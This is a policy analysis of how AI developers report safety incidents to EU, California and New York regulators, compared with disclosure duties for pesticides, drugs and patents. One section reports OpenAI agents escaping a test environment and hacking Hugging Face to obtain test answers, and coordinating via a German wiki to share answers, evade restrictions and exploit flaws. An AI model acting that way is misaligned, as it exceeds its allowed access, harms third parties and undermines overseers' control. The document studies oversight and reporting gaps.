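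The regulators never accepted the innocent explanation. In its suspension order, the DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose the second movement and impeding the agency's oversight. On 1 December the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise settled that case in 2024 for $112,500, and in September of that year it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports.

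Two months later, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. This admission went further than its lawyers' findings. It was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company keeps to certain terms, and Cruise agreed to pay $500,000. The admission was made by the company rather than any named executive, and the law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had called its review unfinished. Still, the firm's report is now outdated on the question of Cruise's intent.

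Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, but the suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

Luu argued that the behaviour Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most big technology companies would have been. This is one engineer's opinion, but if it is even roughly right, AI developers could easily repeat the case without bad intentions, because their legal, government affairs and press teams might each assume that another had told the regulator.

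### Three incidents at OpenAI

In OpenAI's best-known incident, in July 2026, its agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

In a separate incident that began earlier, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to share information between 11 May and 2 July. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, a news agency report, describes how they stored results there, passed each other links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also looked for ways round their own restrictions and tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The four researchers who uncovered this counted 14,666 edits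 by 3,103 agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

The third incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

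Outsiders discovered all three. Even in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only when the victim told it. A duty to share filings doesn't help when the developer hasn't noticed the event.

### Which incident did OpenAI report to Brussels?

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, told the European Commission about the incidents before they became public. Commission officials confirmed this on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine AI developers, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials said their contact with each company was informal and that they might follow up more formally.

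On 7 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but news outlets disagree about which incident it concerned. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) both connect it with the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report on it.

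Euractiv is probably right. In the remarks Swissinfo carried, Regnier discussed the wiki, then confirmed "an incident report" from OpenAI without saying what it was about. Journalists had asked him about the wiki, so it would have been natural to assume that the report was about it too. Euractiv's article is later and goes through the incidents one by one. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal analysis from October, Herbosch (2026) also writes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Some doubt remains because Regnier would not give the filing date, and OpenAI may have reported the wiki after Euractiv published.

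| Incident | Who brought it to light | Formal report to the AI Office by 18 September |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Yes, according to Euractiv |
| DseWiki, May to July | Four outside researchers | No, according to Euractiv; yes, according to TNW |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | No, according to a Commission spokesperson |

OpenAI may have reported one incident and not the others partly because of how it classified them internally. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that OpenAI handled Hugging Face as a security incident, following the usual procedure for a breach, but treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, similar to examples it had already published. The European Code has a deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but no obvious one for a model that behaves in unintended ways and does no measurable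 damage. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly. That seems a fair guess on the facts so far, though the Commission has not publicly ruled that any of the unreported events qualified.

The law may not have required even the Hugging Face report. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and lawyers were unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was internal and never released. Herbosch concluded that the incident was still reportable, but warned that future ones may not be.

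The AI Office found the voluntary disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and demanded detailed information about the incidents in their cybersecurity tests, according to Stegmüller in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among the main news.

### The same event in California

Cal OES said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to widen the law.

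Arnold and Llerena (2026) had worked through the problem in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. With no deaths or injuries, only the deception clause could apply, and it has three parts. On the first part, the models may have deceived OpenAI when they got round its restrictions to obtain the answers, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything. The attack happened during an evaluation, but the second part would still be satisfied if OpenAI had not designed that evaluation to provoke such behaviour, which is arguably the case.

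The last part, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet, because an attack with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the legal definition of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer doesn't have to report an event until it has established that the event involved deception and raised the risk, even though officials need the report to find that out.

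So the AI Office probably has a formal report on the attack, and Cal OES had no right to one. On Cal OES's reading of SB 53, this gap is not a material inconsistency because it comes from different legal questions, and OpenAI would not have misled California by filing nothing. California would still know less than the AI Office about an attack by a company based in San Francisco.

Cal OES may have learned something about the attack in another way. OpenAI could have covered it in one of its periodic summaries on internal use, but those are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

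### More than 80 losses of control

The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI subpoenas, and on 16 November he sued the company. He did not have to rely on SB 53's reporting rules. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53.

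Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about how closely it controlled them. According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

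These are allegations in a three-week-old lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI has publicly described its dealings with governments differently. When it confirmed the wiki incident in September, it said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide and that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events. Later that month it published an internal framework meant to speed up reporting, and disclosed more cases of misalignment with it.

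Comparing the figure of more than 80 losses of control for the Attorney General with the one formal incident report apparently filed with the AI Office by mid-September proves very little. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, and the complaint's opening summary doesn't define "losing control". The term could cover a break-in at another company, or an agent that ignored an instruction for ten seconds inside a sealed test. The subpoenas and the AI Act also have different requirements, since the Act requires formal reports only of serious incidents. The AI Office has also sent OpenAI its own questions, so it may by now have the same figure or a more detailed one.

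The number could still matter a great deal to an official who didn't know it. If the AI Office knew of three incidents and thought they were the only ones, it might treat each as a separate accident and ask how OpenAI had fixed it. An official who knew of 80 would ask how often containment fails, whether the rate is rising and how many of the failures OpenAI caught itself. Those questions could lead to a different decision even if 77 of the 80 were trivial. It is not public whether anyone at the AI Office ever thought there were only three.

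### Why nobody can count the conflicts

Someone has to read both submissions to find a conflict between them. The developer can always do this, but a regulator normally has only the submission it received, and the public often has neither. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information, but a reader won't notice that a well-written report omits something unless they know it should be there.

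Cal OES will publish only anonymised totals, so readers won't be able to match an incident in California with one in Europe. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws also restrict what officials may share from developers' assessments of internal use, which makes it harder for regulators to compare files.

The Cruise case came to light through circumstances that will seldom apply to an AI developer's filings. A woman was badly injured in a city street, nine cameras recorded how it happened, and a local politician talked to *Forbes*. Regulators in the same state were in regular contact. A law firm with access to the company's chats then wrote a long report, which a public commission published online. By contrast, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for seven weeks, and the public learned of it two months after they had stopped. An omission from a confidential model report would be even harder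 to discover, since there might be no victim and no website for researchers to find by chance.

Nobody has proven a conflict between two frontier developers' filings, or between two filings by the same developer. But nobody outside the companies and governments has yet had a pair of confidential AI filings to compare, so this is weak evidence about how common such conflicts are. A developer that sends every authority the same careful account also has no easy way to prove it. In other industries, outsiders who obtained both files have sometimes found gaps. Researchers found, for example, that companies had given pesticide studies to the American regulator and withheld them from European ones.

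## Does any AI law already make developers disclose what they filed elsewhere?

AI laws make developers disclose what they filed elsewhere only in narrow cases. A New York clause will require some developers to send the state copies of incident reports they file with the federal government, once the state recognises a federal reporting standard. The EU AI Act requires some companies to declare that they haven't taken the same application to a second assessor, but this doesn't cover general-purpose models. Otherwise, a regulator that wants to know what a frontier developer has filed elsewhere has to ask, or hope that a ban on misleading statements keeps the company from giving regulators conflicting information.

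### New York's copies of federal reports

New York's clause is part of a scheme to spare developers from reporting the same incident under two sets of rules. Section 1422 of the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) lets DIGIT, the state's AI office, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for New York's incident rules. The federal document must be intended to address catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, but it doesn't have to require developers to report anything to New York.

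A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to DIGIT. From then on, it satisfies New York's reporting duty by meeting the federal standard, and failure to do so breaks New York law. Under subdivision 9, the developer must also send DIGIT copies of the incident reports that the federal standard requires, "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities".

This prevents differences, since both governments receive the same text at about the same time. It could also give New York more information than the state's own rules do. State law makes amended reports optional, but if the federal standard required follow-up reports, New York would be entitled to copies of them. After Larkfield's blackout, DIGIT would then learn that the model had ignored an order to stop, instead of keeping a report that blamed a faulty switch.

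The clause covers only incident reports, though, and only those that go to federal authorities. DIGIT would get no copy of Larkfield's reports to California, Illinois or the AI Office, or of its European model report. Larkfield could also avoid the clause by reporting to New York separately instead of choosing the federal route. It would then not have to give the state a copy of anything it had told federal authorities. So the duty applies only to developers willing to send both governments the same report, and they are probably the least likely to give conflicting accounts.

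DIGIT may also have no federal standard to designate. Davis Polk found no suitable one in May 2026. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, describes it as a way for companies to give the government access to models before release. A voluntary document could qualify in principle, because New York accepts guidance documents, but it would need rules on reporting incidents. An administration official said the framework was complete by 1 August, but the nonprofit Protect Democracy was still trying to get the text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated 7 August.

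### The same scheme without the copies

California's SB 53 contains nearly the same scheme. Cal OES may designate a federal standard, and a developer may declare that it will follow that standard instead of California's incident rules. But the law does not require the developer to send California copies of its federal filings.

If Cal OES ever used this power, it could know less about incidents than it does today. A developer could replace all its incident reports to California with one notice that it reports to the federal government. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports on to the federal government but has no provision for getting federal reports back. Incidents reported only to the federal government could also be missing from California's yearly public totals, which cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

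The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes how New York's legislators borrowed some of SB 53's language. The copying clause is one of New York's few improvements on SB 53.

Officials in California and New York can decline to designate a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, however, that the Illinois emergency agency must designate any federal rules that qualify, in consultation with the Attorney General. Unless Illinois also gets copies, its officials could stop receiving incident reports without having a choice.

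### Europe's rule against applying twice

Annex VII of the EU's AI Act, which sets out how a notified body assesses an AI system, requires the company applying to declare in writing that "the same application has not been lodged with any other notified body". A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private testing company, that an EU country has authorised to check whether products meet European rules before they go on sale. The applicant chooses the notified body and pays it. The applicant makes the declaration when it seeks approval of its quality management system (its internal procedures for building and checking the product), and again when it submits the technical documentation.

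The declaration stops a company from applying to several assessors (notified bodies) at once and keeping the most favourable answer. But it doesn't cover filings with regulators, inside or outside the EU, and a company that has revised its application might argue that it is no longer "the same" one. Separately, the Act requires notified bodies to inform one another of the approvals they refuse.

Few AI systems go through the Annex VII procedure. The Act treats uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking as high-risk, but for most of them the company checks its own compliance. Annex VII applies mainly to biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance. Even then, a company that has fully applied recognised technical standards can choose to assess itself. AI in products such as medical devices generally goes through the procedures in the laws covering those products.

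General-purpose models come under a different chapter of the Act. The AI Office supervises them directly and no notified body certifies them, so a developer has no assessor to choose and no application it could file twice. If another company builds a face recognition product on Larkfield's model, that company makes the declaration, which covers only the product and not Larkfield's model report.

Legislators couldn't extend this wording to frontier models unchanged. A manufacturer needs only one notified body, so it can truthfully declare that it has applied to no others. Larkfield has to file with several authorities by law, so its declaration would have to list its other filings.

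### Would a misleading filing break the law?

The state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither SB 53 nor New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) limits the ban to statements made to the public or to the state's own officials. As written, the ban also covers what a developer writes to EU regulators, though a court might hesitate to apply it that broadly.

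Contradictory filings are the easiest case. If Larkfield tells California that its model cannot assist a serious attack, and tells the AI Office that it could, one of the statements must be false, but the Attorney General would need to see both to know that.

Omissions are harder to challenge, because the ban applies to statements. If Larkfield wrote that its model completed 8% of the cyberattack tasks but didn't mention that the safeguards were on, it would probably mislead readers. If it left the test out, there might be no statement to object to. The Attorney General could argue that a summary of the company's assessments is misleading without the most worrying result. That seems right to me only if the company states or implies that the summary is complete.

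Overstated conclusions fall in between. If a developer reports "no definitive evidence" of a dangerous capability but omits that it cannot rule the capability out, the statement is true, and whether it misleads depends on what an official would conclude from it. An outdated filing is the hardest to challenge because it was accurate when the company submitted it.

The ban may not cover many incident reports. Larkfield's blackout injured two people and was far too small to count as a catastrophe, so an untrue account of its cause is arguably not a statement about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would have to argue that the account concerned how the company managed that risk, or that a false report is not the "compliant document" the law requires.

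The ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. California added this exemption as one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Other changes removed mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

To qualify for the exception, a company needs both good faith and reasonableness. The Cruise paralegal who left the dragging out of the second report may well have acted in good faith, but it would be hard to call that report reasonable when so many colleagues already knew about the dragging. At an AI developer, the exception will matter most when separate teams write the filings and the person preparing the New York summary doesn't know about a result in the European model report. A disclosure duty would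 weaken this defence, because someone at the company would have had to list the European report in the New York filing.

New York is preparing to enforce its law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026) sets the same penalties for misleading statements as for failing to report an incident.

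### Powers to demand the other filing

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis and purpose. A developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine.

This power does not exclude documents that a developer wrote for another authority. The AI Office could ask Larkfield for its quarterly summaries to California if it explained why it needed them, such as to check that the model report left nothing out. SB 53 exempts those summaries from public records requests and requires Cal OES to restrict access to its copies, but it doesn't forbid the developer from sharing them with others.

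The AI Office still has to know enough to ask for a developer's other filings. It has sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their incidents, but it is not public whether it asked for their filings with other governments. Cal OES has less power, because SB 53 requires it to review the incident reports it receives but does not let it demand further documents.

State attorneys general can issue subpoenas and could presumably use them to demand a company's European filings. But they usually need a reason to investigate first, and an omission from a confidential report seldom provides one. If Rob Bonta's complaint about OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas is accurate, even a subpoena may not produce the filings quickly.

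The table compares these routes except the Annex VII declaration, which would reveal none of the five kinds of difference between two frontier developers' filings.

| Difference | New York's copies of federal incident reports | Bans on misleading statements | Document requests and subpoenas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Prevents it | Covered, if it concerns catastrophic risk | Visible once the authority has both filings |
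| Omission | Prevents it | Covered only if it makes a statement misleading | Visible, if the authority knows to ask |
| Overstated conclusion | Prevents it | Possibly covered | Visible, if the other filing gives the evidence |
| Outdated version | Prevents it if the federal standard requires updates | Rarely covered | Visible if the other filing is newer |
| Different legal questions | New York gets answers to the federal questions | Not covered | Visible, but harmless |

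### Does any law ask for filings made abroad?

Neither the frontier AI laws nor the bills proposed in 2026 seem to impose a general duty of this kind. The European Code of Practice comes closest. It requires signatories to include in their model reports any available reports from independent external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If CAISI tested Larkfield's model and counted as such an evaluator, its findings might reach the AI Office this way, but what Larkfield had told CAISI would not.

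Illinois's SB 315 does not appear to require developers to share what they filed abroad. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Illinois would then be relying on another government's oversight, and the bill's synopsis does not mention any right to see what that government received.

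At the federal level, nothing reported about the draft Great American AI Act suggests that it would require developers to disclose foreign filings. If the draft's suspension of state laws covered the RAISE Act, New York might also lose its copying clause just as Congress created a federal standard to which the clause could apply.

New York legislators proposed a stronger state law in October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes quarterly reports on how far a company has automated its AI research, a 72-hour deadline for reporting significant increases in risk, and state-licensed examiners who would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The article mentions no duty to disclose filings made elsewhere. An examiner with access to a company's files could compare those filings anyway, which might work better than requiring the company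 to list them.

DIGIT may not need a new law to ask developers what they have filed elsewhere. New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows it to add reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires the registration statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could try adding a question about which other authorities have received safety submissions from the company.

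A developer might object that the law lists only basic company details, and that safety filings are a different kind of information. DIGIT's legal position would be stronger if it adopted a separate reporting rule. But the registration statement has the practical advantage that developers already have to keep it current, so they would have to update a list of other filings in it too.

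## What do other regulated industries require, and does it work?

Several older industries have had versions of this duty for decades. Pesticide companies have to give EU authorities every safety study they have performed, and drug companies have to report approvals and refusals in other countries. Patent applicants have to reveal information that contradicts their arguments. Foreign companies listed in the United States have to submit what they publish at home. The best evidence on whether such duties work comes from pesticides, where two researchers could compare what companies had filed in the EU and the United States.

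### Nine missing pesticide studies

A company that wants the EU to approve a pesticide's active substance submits a dossier of safety studies, most of which it has paid for. One member state evaluates the dossier, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) organises a review by the others, and the European Commission decides with the member states' support. Since January 2014 the rules have required the dossier to include "a full and unbiased report of the studies conducted". The company may leave out a study that is, for example, scientifically unnecessary, but it must justify the omission. The earlier rules, from 1991, had almost the same wording.

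In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, Mie and Rudén (2023) checked whether companies had followed this rule for studies of harm to the developing brain. In these studies, laboratory staff give a pesticide to pregnant and nursing rats, then examine the offspring's brains, movement, learning and memory. EU law doesn't require these studies for every substance, but companies had sent many of them to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

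The researchers collected the studies that the EPA had received. They kept the 35 full-scale studies that followed official test guidelines and covered substances whose EU dossiers they could read. They then looked for each study in the most recent dossier. If it wasn't there, they searched assessment reports and meeting records to find out when EU officials had learned of it. Nine of the 35 studies (26%) were missing from the dossiers, and the researchers found no justification for any of the omissions.

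Three of the nine omitted studies affected a decision once officials obtained them, and four others could still lower a safety limit or lead to a stricter hazard classification. One made no difference, and the researchers knew too little about the last to judge.

The clearest case is abamectin, an insecticide. Syngenta completed a rat study of it in 2005 and repeated the work in 2007 because the first set of brain measurements was unreliable. The EU approved abamectin in 2008 without seeing either study. Austria, which was evaluating the renewal, asked Syngenta for the studies some time between 2016 and 2018, after regulators elsewhere had already based limits on them. The European Food Safety Authority then set lower limits because the rats' offspring had matured late, and the EU is restricting some earlier uses, such as on apples.

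Ethoprophos, another insecticide, is a more complicated case because EU officials had once evaluated the missing study. Bayer finished it in 2004. Evaluators working for the EPA concluded in January 2005 that the pesticide had affected the young rats' behaviour at every dose. EU officials evaluated the same study that April and reported no behavioural effects, and the EU approved ethoprophos two years later. Bayer then sold ethoprophos to AMVAC, which left the study out of its 2016 renewal dossier but summarised seven older ones on reproduction and development. EFSA noticed the omission in 2017. Mie and Rudén sent it the EPA's conclusions, which EFSA eventually adopted, and the EU refused to renew the approval in 2019, partly because of those conclusions. A list of studies filed in America would have reminded EFSA that the study existed, but not shown that the EPA had interpreted it differently.

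Sometimes the missing study turned out to be reassuring. AMVAC asked the EU to waive a brain-development study of fenamiphos, another former Bayer product, although Bayer had completed one in 2004. When EFSA obtained it, the study changed nothing. But EFSA could not have known that without reading it, and the companies' interpretations were not a safe substitute. In six cases, Mie and Rudén could compare the highest dose that the test laboratory considered harmless to the offspring with the one that a public agency chose. The agency's dose was lower in four.

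EU and national officials already knew of four of the nine studies when the researchers contacted them. They appear to have learned of the other five from the researchers, although Bayer disputes this for one of them.

The 26% figure is not a general rate of concealment. The 35 studies weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 42%. They were also all of one type, which EU law doesn't always require, and companies may be more careful with compulsory tests. The method also can't detect a study that a company withheld from both the EPA and the EU.

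### "Not mandatory"

The companies denied breaking the law. At a European Parliament hearing in July 2023, Syngenta's representative said the company had not submitted its studies because "they were not mandatory" and contained no new information, according to VAN's *‘Outrageous’: MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023), a reprint of a Guardian article. Two Japanese companies had already submitted theirs. ISK said it did so in 2020 and had not been required to earlier, and Nissan Chemical submitted a 2007 study in February 2023.

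Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* gives the most detailed defence. The company points out that it applied for approval of ethoprophos and fenamiphos in 2002, before it had finished the studies in question. It argues that the law at the time required it to report new results only if they suggested that a substance no longer met the approval criteria, and that these results did not. It passed all its studies to AMVAC with the products. For the third substance, fenamidone, it says it told EU authorities that the study existed.

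Bayer has a point about its own applications, because AMVAC filed the renewal dossiers that lacked the ethoprophos and fenamiphos studies. Mie and Rudén acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the original owner or the new applicant was responsible for such gaps. A duty that applies only to the current applicant can fail when a product changes owners.

The argument that the studies weren't mandatory is weaker, because a company that performed a brain-development study had to report it or justify leaving it out, even if it hadn't been required to perform it. Seven of the nine incomplete dossiers date from 2016 or later, when the rule's current wording already applied. None of the companies told the Guardian that it had submitted a justification, according to e-mc2.gr's reprint, *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*.

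The regulators mostly sided with the researchers. Claire Bury, a senior Commission official, called the omissions a breach of the companies' legal obligations. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, said his agency would probably disagree with how the industry judged relevance. Germany's risk assessment institute (BfR) was more cautious about the law. Its *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023) noted that brain-development studies become compulsory only when there are signs of a possible effect, but held that companies should generally submit all available studies anyway.

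Bury also told the hearing that none of the missing studies would have been a "decisive factor" in a decision. That seems inconsistent with the case of abamectin, where EFSA based its new limits on the missing studies, unless she meant only whether the EU would have approved the substances at all. A regulator can also reasonably want a study that wouldn't have been decisive. For the insecticide pymetrozine, the EU's chemicals agency found several minor effects in three studies, one of which was missing from the original dossier. The effects would probably not have justified a hazard classification individually, but together they did.

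Whoever was right, the omissions had few consequences for the companies. Only the member states can penalise companies for them, and none is known to have done so.

### Registering a study before it starts

In March 2021, before the researchers published their results, the EU began requiring companies to notify EFSA of any study they commission or carry out to support an application. The requirement is in Article 32b of the General Food Law, which Regulation 2019/1381 inserted, and it applies to studies commissioned from then on. The notification must give the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned end dates. Laboratories in the EU must send their own notification and name the company that hired them.

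EFSA therefore learns about a study from two sources before anyone knows its result. If a company later omits a notified study from its application without a valid justification, the application is invalid. The company can resubmit it with the study, but the assessment starts only six months later. The same delay applies if the company relies on a study it never notified. If EFSA notices a gap only during its assessment, it suspends the assessment until six months after the company supplies the missing data.

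Mie and Rudén think the rule effectively ends the practice for new studies if officials enforce it strictly. But it may not cover the kind of case they studied. It applies to studies meant "to support an application" on which EFSA will give an opinion, and a company could argue that it did a study only because the American regulator wanted one. An EFSA spokesperson described the rule more broadly in Lawler (2023), *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU*, saying it requires companies to share "all safety studies" about their products.

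The second notification would not have helped much either. Laboratories outside the EU have to notify EFSA only if an agreement with their country provides for it. Of the nine missing studies, three came from a Bayer laboratory in Kansas, five came from laboratories in England, which has since left the EU, and one came from an unknown laboratory.

It is too early to measure the effect on pesticides. Companies seldom repeat old studies when an approval comes up for renewal, and of the 318 ordinary substances approved when Mie and Rudén wrote, only four had first been approved in the previous five years. So for many years, most of the evidence will be studies that nobody had to register.

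Early figures exist for novel foods, such as new ingredients, which fall under the same rule. According to Meat-Milk's *EFSA a respins un mare numar de cereri de autorizatii*, a trade report, EFSA had evaluated 19 of 51 new applications and rejected ten, all over the notification of studies. So officials do use the sanction, but it is less clear whether they use it against the right failures. A guest article in NutraIngredients (2023) on the rejections found that 71% of the tests at issue concerned a food's composition and stability, and some were only certificates of analysis. Applicants had generally notified their animal and human safety studies correctly.

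After a complaint, the European Ombudsman's inquiry *How the European Commission and the European Food Safety Authority apply procedural* (2024) examined the consequences of late notification for novel foods and found no maladministration. Applicants may well feel, though, that six months is a heavy penalty for a missing certificate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025) extends study notification to chemicals more generally. The new duty applies from 2 November 2027, according to Transition Pathways, an EU website.

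### Medicines: other countries' decisions and data

European drug law requires companies to report other regulators' decisions as well as data. Under Article 8 of Directive 2001/83/EC, a company applying for approval must supply copies of any approval from another country, inside or outside the EU. It must also give details of "any decision to refuse authorisation" anywhere, with the reasons. For pending applications, it must list only the EU member states that are examining one.

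The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for evidence instead. Its rule on drug applications, 21 CFR 314.50, requires the company to describe and analyse all other relevant information on safety and effectiveness "from any source, foreign or domestic". That includes unpublished papers and experience from selling the drug abroad. While the FDA is considering the application, the company must also send safety updates, the first after four months.

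These duties could reveal different information. Suppose a company has tested a drug in Spain and the FDA has refused to approve it. Under the European rule, the company must tell European officials about the refusal and the FDA's reasons. If the EU had refused the drug first, the American rule would entitle the FDA to the Spanish results but would not expressly require the company to submit the EU's reasons. The European rule looks more useful in cases like ethoprophos, where the important information was another regulator's interpretation.

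Nobody seems to have checked compliance with either rule in the way that Mie and Rudén did for pesticides, but there is good evidence on how often drug regulators disagree and why. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki et al., 2020), by staff at the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), compares the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications. The agencies agreed on approval more than 90% of the time. When they disagreed, the most common reason was that they had drawn different conclusions about how well the drug worked, and the second most common was that they had received different clinical data. The EMA often had extra trials or, especially for cancer drugs, longer follow-up of the same patients, because companies tended to apply to the FDA first.

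So some of the disagreements arose because the regulators had different data, often for an innocent reason. A company that files in America in January and in Europe in September will have more results by September. The FDA would want those results if it hadn't yet decided, and its rule on safety updates covers at least some of them.

Other comparisons suggest that regulators can disagree over the same evidence. *FDA first to global follow-on* looked at cancer drugs that the FDA had approved by a fast route and other agencies had approved later. In 19 of 28 cases, the EMA used the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis. The Australian regulator matched the FDA fully in five of 18 cases, and did not decide faster in those five.

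*New drug submissions in Canada* compared a small sample of ten drugs that both Health Canada and the EMA had reviewed. The two agencies considered the same information in five cases, but in two of those the company withdrew its submission in Canada and won approval in Europe. For volanesorsen, a drug for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, both the information and the outcome differed. In the other four cases, an outsider couldn't tell whether the agencies had received the same information, even though drug regulators publish far more about their decisions than AI regulators do.

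Disclosure can help regulators see whether they disagree because they have different evidence or because they weigh the evidence differently. If they have different evidence, the company can send what is missing. Disclosure won't make regulators agree, and a good disclosure rule doesn't have to. Drug regulators can also ask one another directly under confidentiality agreements, and they sometimes review applications jointly.

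Drug companies face serious penalties for withholding data. Mie and Rudén contrast the pesticide omissions with GlaxoSmithKline, which pleaded guilty in 2012 to not giving the FDA certain safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia and accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million. The case concerned data withheld from one regulator rather than a difference between filings to two, but a company deciding what to put in a foreign filing would presumably take it into account.

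### A patent lost over an earlier filing

American patent law has the most direct rule against telling two agencies different things. Under the patent office's Rule 56, everyone substantively involved in a patent application must disclose information they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent. This includes information that "refutes, or is inconsistent with, a position the applicant takes" in arguing for the patent. An examiner has little time to look for such information, and much of it may be in a confidential file at another agency.

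Belcher Pharmaceuticals showed what can happen when an applicant ignores this. In 2012 it asked the FDA to approve an injectable form of adrenaline. It proposed changing the acidity during manufacture from an "old" range of pH 2.8 to 3.3 to a "new" range of 2.4 to 2.6, and called the difference very minor. The FDA asked how the new range would affect adrenaline's loss of strength. Belcher's consultants warned that deviating from the old range would delay approval, so Belcher went back to the old range.

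In 2014, Belcher's chief executive applied for a patent on adrenaline with a pH of 2.8 to 3.3. The examiner objected that an earlier Canadian patent application already described an adrenaline injection with a pH of 2.2 to 5.0. Belcher's side replied that the narrower range "was unexpectedly found to be critical" to keeping the drug potent, and the examiner accepted this and allowed the patent. Nobody told the examiner that Belcher had described the same range to the FDA as old. Belcher had also bought three batches of a competitor's adrenaline and had them tested, which showed pH values of 2.9, 2.9 and 3.1.

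The contradiction came to light because Belcher sued Hospira, another drug company, for infringing the patent. Hospira argued in its defence that Belcher had deceived the patent office, and a trial court agreed in 2020. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, upheld the decision in *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc* (2021), and Belcher could no longer enforce the patent.

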